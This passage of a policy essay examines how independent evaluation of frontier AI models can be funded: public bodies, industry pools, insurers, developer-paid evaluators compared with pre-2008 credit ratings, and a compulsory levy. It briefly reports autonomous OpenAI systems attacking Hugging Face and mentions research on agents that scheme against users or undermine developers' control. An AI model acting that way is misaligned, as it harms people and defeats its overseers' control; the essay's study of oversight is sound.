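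An arm's-length board would give AISI some independence from ministers. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts, is a useful model. The law gives it complete discretion over how it does its work, and the chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to dismiss its leading members. AISI has no such protection because it is a directorate of a ministry.

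This would be harder to copy in the United States, where an AI regulator with the power to compel access could not safely rely on its leaders being protected from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single head of a powerful consumer agency at will. In May 2025, the Court let President Trump keep two members of multi-member boards out of office while they challenged their removal, although the law allowed dismissal only for specific causes.

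Congress could instead fund a private non-profit that has its own board and can pay salaries above the federal scale. It funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting this way for decades, approving the money two years ahead to protect broadcasters from political pressure. In July 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation began to shut down.

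## Industry pools: consortia of the companies checked, and of those who bear the losses

Companies can also pay for evaluation through a pooled fund, without waiting for legislation. Several payers give money to a separate body, which decides how to spend it. This is better than paying an evaluator directly, because the developer doesn't choose who evaluates it. But if membership is voluntary, the fund's managers know that a company can leave if it dislikes the results.

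### Fees, votes and the right to leave

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) works to make open-source software more secure, and it publishes most of its rules. Its top membership level, premier, is listed at $250,000 to $270,000 a year and includes a vote on the governing board. Other member companies pay $5,000 to $50,000, depending on their number of employees, and together elect at most three board members. Universities and non-profits join free.

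Under OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), the board sets the budget and cannot commit more than the foundation has raised. A nine-member technical council recommends which projects to fund. People who work on the projects elect six members, and the board appoints three. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that houses OpenSSF, holds the money and charges 6% to 9% for administration.

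Companies can easily leave such a pool. Under the Linux Foundation's membership agreement for a sister project, OpenChain, companies renew yearly after their first two years. A company that lets its membership lapse can go on using the software.

A pool's independence depends partly on who sits on the board, who picks the projects, and how far ahead the members have committed their money. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 20 board members, 18 of whom work for member companies. The technical council gives other people a say, though over small sums. It awarded $663,248 to 14 projects in 2025, up from $100,000 for five the year before.

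Advance commitments matter most in a small pool. OpenSSF has about 15 premier members, so losing one would cost it roughly 7% of its premier membership fees. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has six members and took in $3 million in its 2025 financial year. If its members paid equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. If each had committed to three years of fees, the Forum could publish a harsh report in the first year and still collect their fees for the next two.

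### Heartbleed and the code everyone shared

Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed passwords across the web, was in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, yet it had received only about $2,000 a year in donations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014). Less than three weeks after the flaw became public, twelve companies, including Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, agreed to back a new pool, the Core Infrastructure Initiative.

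The Linux Foundation asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years and gave it a seat on the steering committee, eWeek reported. Five more companies joined in May, and funding reached $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). OpenSSL got two full-time developers and an outside audit. The Linux Foundation (2014) also appointed an advisory board of outsiders, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, but the paying companies kept the seats on the steering committee.

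The Initiative's founders wanted to raise money before a crisis, not only after one, and they partly succeeded. OpenSSF replaced the Initiative in 2020, and in October 2021 it announced $10 million in new commitments from its members. That December a severe flaw became public in Log4j, another widely used piece of free software. Two months later Google and Microsoft gave $5 million to start Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work at important projects, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. AWS later joined them. Alpha-Omega (2024) said it wanted to preserve the efficient decision-making that had made it successful, which is easier with three funders than with the 117 members OpenSSF now has.

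The crisis in 2026 came from AI. AWS cites Anthropic's report that one of Anthropic's models had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March. By then Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem, but said OpenSSF had people who could help maintainers sort through reports of flaws.

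Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation as part of Project Glasswing, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using its models, or up to 25 times its cash donations. The Apache Software Foundation used the $1.5 million to start an initiative that will run for at least three years and aims to raise $10 million.

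A newer pool, Akrites, began in June. Its members include AI developers, banks and security companies, and Alpha-Omega provides some of its initial funding. The members share a team that handles reports of serious software flaws and works with maintainers to fix them. If important software has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it. Endor Labs, a member, said fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months had been fixed (Linux Foundation, 2026).

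### Why tests are harder to pool

Companies paid for this work because a flaw in shared code could hurt all of them, and they could fix it without embarrassment. A bad audit of OpenSSL didn't hurt Google's reputation, for example, because OpenSSL wasn't a Google product. Each company also paid little compared with what one serious break-in would have cost it. The free-rider problem remained, since thousands of other companies used the code and paid nothing, but a few dozen large companies had enough at stake to pay anyway.

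A test of a developer's model is different because a bad result identifies a particular company. Suppose six developers fund tests that rank their models by safety. The one that expects to come last has the most to lose, so it leaves. The developer in fifth place now expects to come last, so it has a reason to leave too. The safest developer would like to stay, but it can advertise its good results without a pool.

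Akrites keeps flaws confidential until a fix is ready, which protects everyone who uses the software. But if a pool kept a developer's test results confidential in the same way, it would protect the developer, and customers would keep using the model without knowing about the problem.

Developers share some interests. A disaster involving one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them, so careful developers gain from pressure on careless ones. They also face many of the same attackers. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). This is probably the easiest kind of cooperation for them, because they can learn about each other's problems without telling the public.

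### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Most of the six board members work in policy or public affairs. The Forum says it does not lobby.

The AI Safety Fund is a separate fund for outside research. Its money came from the four founding companies, Jaan Tallinn and three foundations: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Packard and Schmidt also fund METR, so some of the money came from donors who were already paying for evaluation.

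The fund, which opened in October 2023, totals $12 million, according to the annual report. It paid out $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. That would leave at most $2.8 million, before administrative costs. The whole fund would not cover one evaluator's annual budget of $16.45 million.

When the first grants went out in 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over running the fund. An association that six developers control now awards grants to people who study those developers' models, though there is no sign that the developers forced Meridian out.

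The second round attracted more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions a rigorous review but doesn't name the reviewers. The fund was also slow. The call for proposals went out in late 2024, and the announcement came in December 2025, by which time developers had replaced many of the models that applicants had in mind.

The grants have paid for useful tools. SecureBio wrote 322 questions, many with original photographs, that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Other recipients include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois, which is studying how well agents can carry out cyberattacks.

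The 11 project titles in the second round include no company or model names. This is to be expected from a pool of developers, who can agree more easily to fund better tests than to publish one another's results. But better tests can still embarrass them. SecureBio's questions, for example, are available to regulators and academics, who can run them on any member's model and publish the score.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page limits the remaining money to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks and announces no new contributions from developers. The four founding companies could clearly afford to add to the fund. In March 2026, they all joined in giving open-source security more than the fund had ever received, and Google's own AI laboratory also contributed.

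In its account of outside testing, the Frontier Model Forum describes what its members do or are considering, but sets no standard they must meet. It leaves developers to decide when to bring in outside assessors and how much those assessors examine.

### A benchmark that developers helped to write

MLCommons, another industry association, has gone further by publishing safety grades. Its benchmark, AILuminate, tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts that invite dangerous or illegal answers, in categories such as violent crime and child exploitation. It grades the chatbot on a five-point scale from poor to excellent. Most of the grades depend on how often the chatbot gives a bad answer compared with a reference built from smaller, openly available models.

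Staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped to write the benchmark, alongside academics and civil society groups, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The companies therefore helped to decide what counts as a bad answer. However, MLCommons (2025) said that the models it graded had no advance knowledge of the prompts and no access to the system that judged their answers, which would have prevented the companies from simply training their models on the questions. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* acknowledges that the work would not be possible without sponsors.

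Developers probably accept these grades because the test is the same for everyone and the stakes are fairly low. A company graded "good" rather than "very good" might lose a few customers, while a finding that its model can plan a biological attack could stop a launch. The benchmark covers only answers to prompts, so a model could earn a high grade and still behave badly as an agent with access to someone's email.

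### Ways to keep payers out of the decisions

Other industries have found ways to take money from companies while limiting their control. Kalkar and colleagues compare several, including three that began as voluntary arrangements.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals from people whose posts Facebook or Instagram has removed. Meta put the money into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot punish a ruling by withdrawing what it has already given. Its initial funding was $130 million over six years, or about $21.7 million a year. The trust's legal entity, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and nobody can end one early without the trustees' consent. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, so Meta's influence grows as the money runs down.

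The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution harms people, receives money from vehicle manufacturers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis, which manufacturers had helped to fund, broadly confirmed them and strengthened the case for regulating pollution.

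The International Accord grew out of an agreement that clothing brands and unions signed after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Brands pay for factory inspections and safety programmes on a sliding scale, but unions share control, and the agreement is legally binding. It also helps that the inspectors check the brands' suppliers rather than the brands themselves, because a brand can blame a supplier for faults such as a cracked wall. OpenAI could not shift the blame for a flaw in its own model this way.

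| | Who pays | What limits the payers' control | What the payers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Meta | An irrevocable trust, with trustees who must approve dismissals | Decline to top up the trust |
| Health Effects Institute | Vehicle manufacturers and the US government | Separate committees for research and review | Stop funding future work |
| International Accord | Clothing brands | A binding contract and unions with a share of control | Refuse to sign or renew |

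Developers could combine these devices. If the Forum's six members each put $16.45 million into an irrevocable trust, the trust could fund the evaluator in the worked budget for six years, ignoring inflation and interest. One committee with no developers' staff could choose the tests, and another could review the reports before publication. The contract could require every member to give the evaluator access for all six years, even after a bad result.

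None of this requires a law, but each developer would have to sign away its power to retaliate, and some would probably refuse. Several large American retailers, including Walmart, refused to join the Bangladesh accord and set up a rival scheme that did not give unions the power they had under the accord. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that voluntary pools depend too much on companies' goodwill, and propose compulsory fees instead.

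### Crash tests that insurers pay for

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) avoids this difficulty because American car insurers pay for it and the carmakers it checks aren't members. Insurers face larger injury claims when a car protects its passengers badly, so they have a reason to want accurate ratings even when the ratings embarrass a manufacturer.

Like the government's road safety agency, IIHS buys cars from dealers and crashes them. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Eight of the first 11 models tested, all luxury or near-luxury cars, earned one of the two lowest ratings. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, but some did so only on the driver's side, the side IIHS tested. IIHS then began testing the passenger's side too. A pool of carmakers might eventually have made the same change, but IIHS could make it without carmakers'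 permission.

Insurers' interests do not exactly match the public's. They care about repair bills, for example, and IIHS has run low-speed tests to show which bumpers are expensive to fix. Competition may also eventually force insurers to pass on much of the saving from safer cars through lower premiums. But insurers rarely gain from hiding a dangerous design, and most drivers would also like cheaper repairs.

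IIHS can also check its ratings against real crashes. It found that drivers of cars with the top rating in an older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest. Insurers can tell from such a figure that the tests measure something they pay for.

### What AI insurers have at stake

AI insurance is much younger. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, began covering the performance of AI products in 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, started selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI product performs worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, has written a safety standard for AI agents and offers both testing against that standard and insurance.

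These insurers have good reason to test a customer's product before insuring it, but much less reason to publish comparisons of frontier models, which rival insurers could use for free. An insurer with a few dozen AI customers can test each customer's product and keep the results private.

If good public tests reduced insurers' claims by an amount equal to 2% of premiums, insurers sharing the $16.45 million cost of one evaluator would together need roughly $820 million a year in AI premiums to recover it. Specialist AI insurance is probably still well short of that. By comparison, Americans spend more than $300 billion a year on car insurance, and 2% of that is more than $6 billion.

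Ordinary policies also expose insurers to losses from AI. If a company's chatbot gives a customer disastrous advice, the company's insurer may have to pay under a general liability policy, even though nobody thought about chatbots when writing it. This exposure could give large insurers a reason to fund tests now, but many are trying to remove it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that adopts them has less to lose from a bad model, and so less reason to fund tests.

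Even a large AI insurance market would leave gaps. A policy that pays at most $10 million costs the insurer the same whether the damage is $10 million or $10 billion, so insurers will care more about common failures, such as bad advice or leaked data, than about the catastrophes that worry governments. The main exception is a flaw that hits many customers at once. If the same model failed 2,000 companies with $1 million policies, their insurers could owe $2 billion. Companies like Munich Re, which cover other insurers' largest losses, have the best reason to pay for tests of that risk.

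Insurers also can't yet check AI tests against a long record of claims, the way IIHS checks its ratings against crashes. They could start by pooling anonymous claims data, which would help them price policies and show evaluators which failures cost the most.

Large users of AI may be ready to pay sooner. Citi and JPMorganChase joined Akrites because flaws in shared software could cost them money directly. JPMorganChase wants the pool to judge its success by how many fixes reach working systems, not by how many it publishes. A bank that relies on an AI model has a similar interest in knowing how the model fails and, unlike the developer, has little reason to hide those failures.

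## When the developer hires its own evaluator

Insurers and banks are still deciding whether to pay for AI tests, but developers have already begun hiring evaluators to work inside their offices. When a company chooses and pays its own evaluator, the arrangement is called issuer-pays, a term from the bond market, where the company issuing a bond pays for the bond's credit rating. Issuer-pays can raise a lot of money for testing quickly, but it has gone badly wrong in the bond market.

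### How leniency wins repeat business

Suppose a developer wants an outside opinion that its new model is safe to release, and asks three evaluators for a preliminary view. All three are honest, but the evidence is mixed, and each has a 40% chance of concluding that the model is safe. If the developer had to accept the first opinion, it would have a 40% chance of getting a favourable one. If it can consult all three and hire whichever likes the model best, that chance rises to 78%. Customers then read one favourable report and don't learn about the other two opinions.

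Nobody in this example has softened a finding. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled the same process in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* and showed that it gets worse as products become more complex, because honest raters then disagree more. Three evaluators who count a model's correct answers on a maths test will get nearly the same score, but they may differ widely if they judge whether the model would deceive its developer. The developer gains more by shopping around when evaluators differ widely.

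Over time, relying on developers for money also makes evaluators more lenient. A strict evaluator wins fewer contracts and must either loosen its standards or shrink while lenient rivals grow. An evaluator that tests two models a year for one developer, at $2 million a test, earns $4 million from that client, about a quarter of the example budget of $16.45 million. The developer doesn't need to threaten anyone, because the evaluator's director already knows how much income would be lost if the client left.

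### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. For most of the twentieth century, investors paid the agencies by subscribing to their publications. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. One common explanation is that the free-rider problem arose again when cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying for them.

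The four-year gap between the two switches lets economists separate the effect of payment from other causes. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings that both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. S&P's ratings rose to match after it started charging issuers too. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where it had the most to gain.

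In the 2000s, rating mortgage securities was the rating agencies' fastest-growing business. A bank would buy thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layers absorbed the first losses, which protected the layers above. The agency decided how large the bottom layers had to be for the top layer to earn AAA, the highest rating.

Suppose a bank had a $1 billion pool of mortgages. A rating agency that demanded a 20% cushion would let it sell $800 million of AAA securities, while one that accepted 15% would let it sell $850 million. AAA securities fetched better prices, partly because regulations and investment rules steered many buyers towards them, so the bank would have a strong reason to choose the second agency, even if it charged a higher fee.

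The agencies knew that they lost business by being strict. A US Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) published emails from 2004 in which S&P staff reported losing a large deal to Moody's because S&P had wanted a larger cushion against losses, and discussed changing their criteria because of the "threat of losing deals". S&P charged up to $750,000 to rate one of the more complicated packages.

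The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the crash for Congress, traced how much Moody's came to depend on this work:

| | 2000 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's revenue from complex securities, including mortgages | $199 million | $887 million |
| Share of Moody's total revenue | 33% | 44% |

Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them. House prices had fallen nationwide, which the agencies had treated as very unlikely. An agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake, so the 83% is not a measure of bias. The study of 1970s bonds is better evidence that payment by issuers raises ratings, although it deals with a simpler product.

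More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. If developers choose their own evaluators, a government should therefore not expect to improve AI evaluation just by encouraging more evaluators to set up.

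### When reputation restrains the judge

Defenders of issuer-pays answer that a rating is worth buying only if investors believe it, so an agency that sells lenient ratings will eventually lose its customers. Corporate bonds provide good evidence for this. Covitz and Harrison (2003), two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether agencies delayed downgrades to please the companies that paid them, and found that concern for reputation mattered more. Ratings of corporate bonds also held up much better in 2008 than ratings of mortgage securities, although issuers paid for both.

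*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a model in which reputation keeps a rating agency honest only while enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products bring in most of its income, the agency earns more by being lenient now than it expects to lose when investors find out.

Thousands of companies issued corporate bonds, so a rating agency could risk offending one, and a default soon exposed a bad rating. A much smaller group of banks put together the mortgage deals, and few investors could check those ratings themselves.

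Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market. There are only a handful of developers, few customers can tell a thorough test from a superficial one, and a danger that an evaluator missed may not become apparent for years. A specialist evaluator that depended on developers' fees would get nearly all its income from work where concern for its reputation restrains it least. A large consultancy with thousands of other clients would be in a stronger position, provided it had no other business with the developer to protect.

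The rating agencies' own reputations also did not suffer enough to end the arrangement. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle with American authorities over their pre-crisis ratings. Both companies still dominate the market, and issuers still pay them.

### Anthropic hires Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer, continuing, "employee-like" access. He cited the officials who work inside some banks as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. It came after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't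 be enough* (2026).

On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

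That is $200 million a year from each, enough for twelve evaluators with the worked budget. But both figures are expected amounts, and they cover building capacity in the whole area, so Anthropic's billion is not simply a fee to Accenture.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government money would be better. It had already asked for both in a policy framework published in June. Anthropic's openness about the problem is welcome, but Accenture still has the same incentives.

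Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, which made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Anthropic described a joint service to help companies adopt AI in their engineering teams, along with products for banks, hospitals and government agencies. Accenture is now the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc.

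If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude sometimes reveals one customer's data to another, publishing the finding would alarm the banks and hospitals that Accenture's consultants are trying to interest in Claude. Accenture could lose more in consulting sales than it earns from evaluation, even if Anthropic never complained. TechInformed reported that Accenture also made a deal with OpenAI eight days before its deal with Anthropic. Having both deals makes Accenture less dependent on either developer, but gives it a stake in public confidence in both.

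American law addresses a similar conflict of interest in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, but no such ban covers AI evaluators.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed rules for evaluators in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have funding they can count on even after they report bad news. Accenture does not meet the first condition. But some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio,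 smaller evaluators that would benefit from a rule keeping large consultancies out.

### The evaluators named since

Anthropic widened its list of evaluators in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR and SecureBio alongside Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others. It also lists Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it is harder to tell how much Accenture's developers depend on Claude Code.

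METR takes no money from developers, so its work at Anthropic only half fits the issuer-pays model. Anthropic chose the evaluator, but donors pay for it. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gyges argues that METR still cannot check Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR at any time. A developer that chooses its evaluator can also decline to invite that evaluator back, even if it has never paid them.

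Still, developers' rivals and critics took seriously METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the results led to calls for new regulation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers told NPR that the programme was much narrower than Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

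Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Because the engagement is short, OpenAI will soon have to decide whether to invite Apollo back.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers to help them improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. An offer like that might tempt an evaluator's owners more than any fee. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but an evaluator with investors may struggle to convince outsiders that its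 owners will never sell to a client.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed client

Epoch AI accepted OpenAI's terms too readily when it contracted to write the FrontierMath benchmark for the company. It published the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, so many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had not known that OpenAI was paying for them.

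The arrangement became controversial in January 2025, after a contractor complained about it online. Epoch AI's leaders admitted they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. They also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the questions, but that the agreement was verbal.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, apparently with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of questions. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders had no good way to check, because OpenAI had paid for the test without being named as the funder and had announced its own results.

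Afterwards, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors from the start who was funding a project and who would have access to their work. It created the set of 50 withheld questions, and when it wrote a harder tier of 50 problems in 2025, it withheld 20 of them from OpenAI. It also publishes who owns the questions and who can see them.

These changes cost little compared with writing hundreds of research-level problems. An evaluator can refuse a secrecy clause without spending anything, but it risks losing the client, which is a serious risk when it has no other likely funder.

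### Who chooses and who pays under the new laws

A law can require outside evaluation and still let developers hire the evaluator. Most of the American laws and proposals work this way. Some establish a list of qualified evaluators and let the developer choose from it.

| | Who decides which evaluators qualify | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The law sets general standards | The developer | The developer |
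| California SB 813 (July 2026 version) | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company |
| Federal draft, the Great American AI Act | A federal centre, by licence | The developer | The developer |
| White House accord | Nobody | The developer | The developer |

Of the states covered here, Illinois goes furthest in making audits compulsory. From 2028, developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis that compares the two states, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must also report any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings.

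Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This works for accountants, who have had generations to agree on them. AI auditors have far fewer agreed standards, so a developer can look for an auditor whose idea of best practice suits it. The audit also covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer follows its own published safety plan, so an auditor could correctly report that a developer had followed a weak plan.

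California has taken longer to require independent audits. Legislators put the requirement into several AI bills, including early versions of the state's 2025 law on frontier models, but by July 2026 none had become law with it intact. Trade associations argued that the state should not require audits while AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no professional standards. They had a point about the standards, but few firms will train AI auditors until the law requires developers to hire them.

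SB 813 is meant to supply the missing standards. In its July version, a seven-member commission would write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for companies that want to show they do better. The state would designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), qualified to judge whether companies meet the advanced standard. A companion bill, AB 1405, would set up a registry of auditors, and SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

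The July version let companies decide whether to seek an advanced assessment. This could recreate the incentives in the market for AAA bond ratings, since a company paying for a mark of quality would prefer an IVO that was likely to award it. The risk is smaller than it was with bonds because the commission would write the standard, while the rating agencies wrote their own. The commission would also set procedures for suspending auditors, taking conflicts of interest into account. But the commission itself would include two representatives of businesses that develop or use AI.

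Legislators amended SB 813 four more times after the July hearing, so the law may differ from the July version. The governor approved it on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The centre would receive the results, could refer problems to the attorney general, and could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence. An IVO that audited its clients leniently would therefore risk losing all of them. This would deter lenient audits only if the centre had enough skilled staff to notice them, and CAISI, the existing centre of the same name, has been losing officials.

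The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed one covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a developer can replace an evaluator it dislikes or do without one.

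### Why let developers pay at all

Direct payment is quick. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture within days of Amodei's commitment, while the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund spent about a year on its second round of grants.

Developers can also spend very large sums on evaluation. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion, more than 80 times the AI Safety Fund's total of $12 million. A developer can pay for work that fits no donor's programme, such as checking a safeguard the week before a launch.

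Companies that create a risk should also pay to have it checked, because that is fair. Otherwise, taxpayers and charities subsidise some of the most valuable companies in the world. A $2 million evaluation would cost a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold about 0.4% of its revenue, and the cost would be negligible for the largest developers.

Issuer-pays evaluation is an improvement when the developer would otherwise test its models alone. Outside staff may notice flaws that employees have stopped seeing, and a private report can still lead the developer to fix them. The arrangement works worst when the public relies on the evaluator's verdict, because the developer then gains most from a lenient one.

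All of these advantages come from having the developer pay, and none of them requires it to choose who gets the money.

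## Charging developers a fee and letting someone else choose the evaluator

A law can make developers pay for evaluation without letting them choose the evaluator. Each developer would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the evaluators and pay them from the fund. Kalkar and colleagues, who propose such a scheme, list eight American laws and bills on AI evaluation and describe no such levy in any of them. But economists have tested most of the idea on polluting factories in India, where it worked well.

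### From the levy to the appeal

Suppose a developer is about to release a model under the scheme that Kalkar and colleagues propose. It would go through seven steps.

1. **Levy.** The law makes the developer pay an evaluation fee in advance. It owes the fee whatever the tests find, so it cannot withhold the money after a bad report. Its rivals owe the fee too, which deals with free-riding.
2. **Collection.** The fund can take legal action against a developer that doesn't pay. Without that power it would be another voluntary pool, which the company with the most to hide could leave.
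3. **Separate fund.** An administrator holds the money, and outside accountants check its books every year. Neither developers nor evaluators have a role in governing it, so they can't steer the spending.
4. **Assignment.** Evaluators bid for the job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run. A committee rules out the inadequate plans and only then compares prices. The developer can no longer shop around for a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator can't win with a cheap, careless plan.
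5. **Payment by milestone.** The fund pays when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report. Good news and bad news earn the same, and finding more flaws earns nothing extra, so the evaluator has no reason to flatter or exaggerate.
6. **Re-checking.** An evaluator on a fixed fee could do very little work and keep the money. An oversight body therefore reviews some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator with unsupported conclusions must redo the work at its own expense.
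7. **Appeal.** The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, and can dispute a finding before a panel that had no part in the original work. It gets protection from incompetent evaluators but no chance to pick a friendlier one.

The administrator pays for completed stages of work, so it doesn't need to see the findings. This makes it harder for anyone at the fund to reward a welcome result.

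### The experiment in Gujarat

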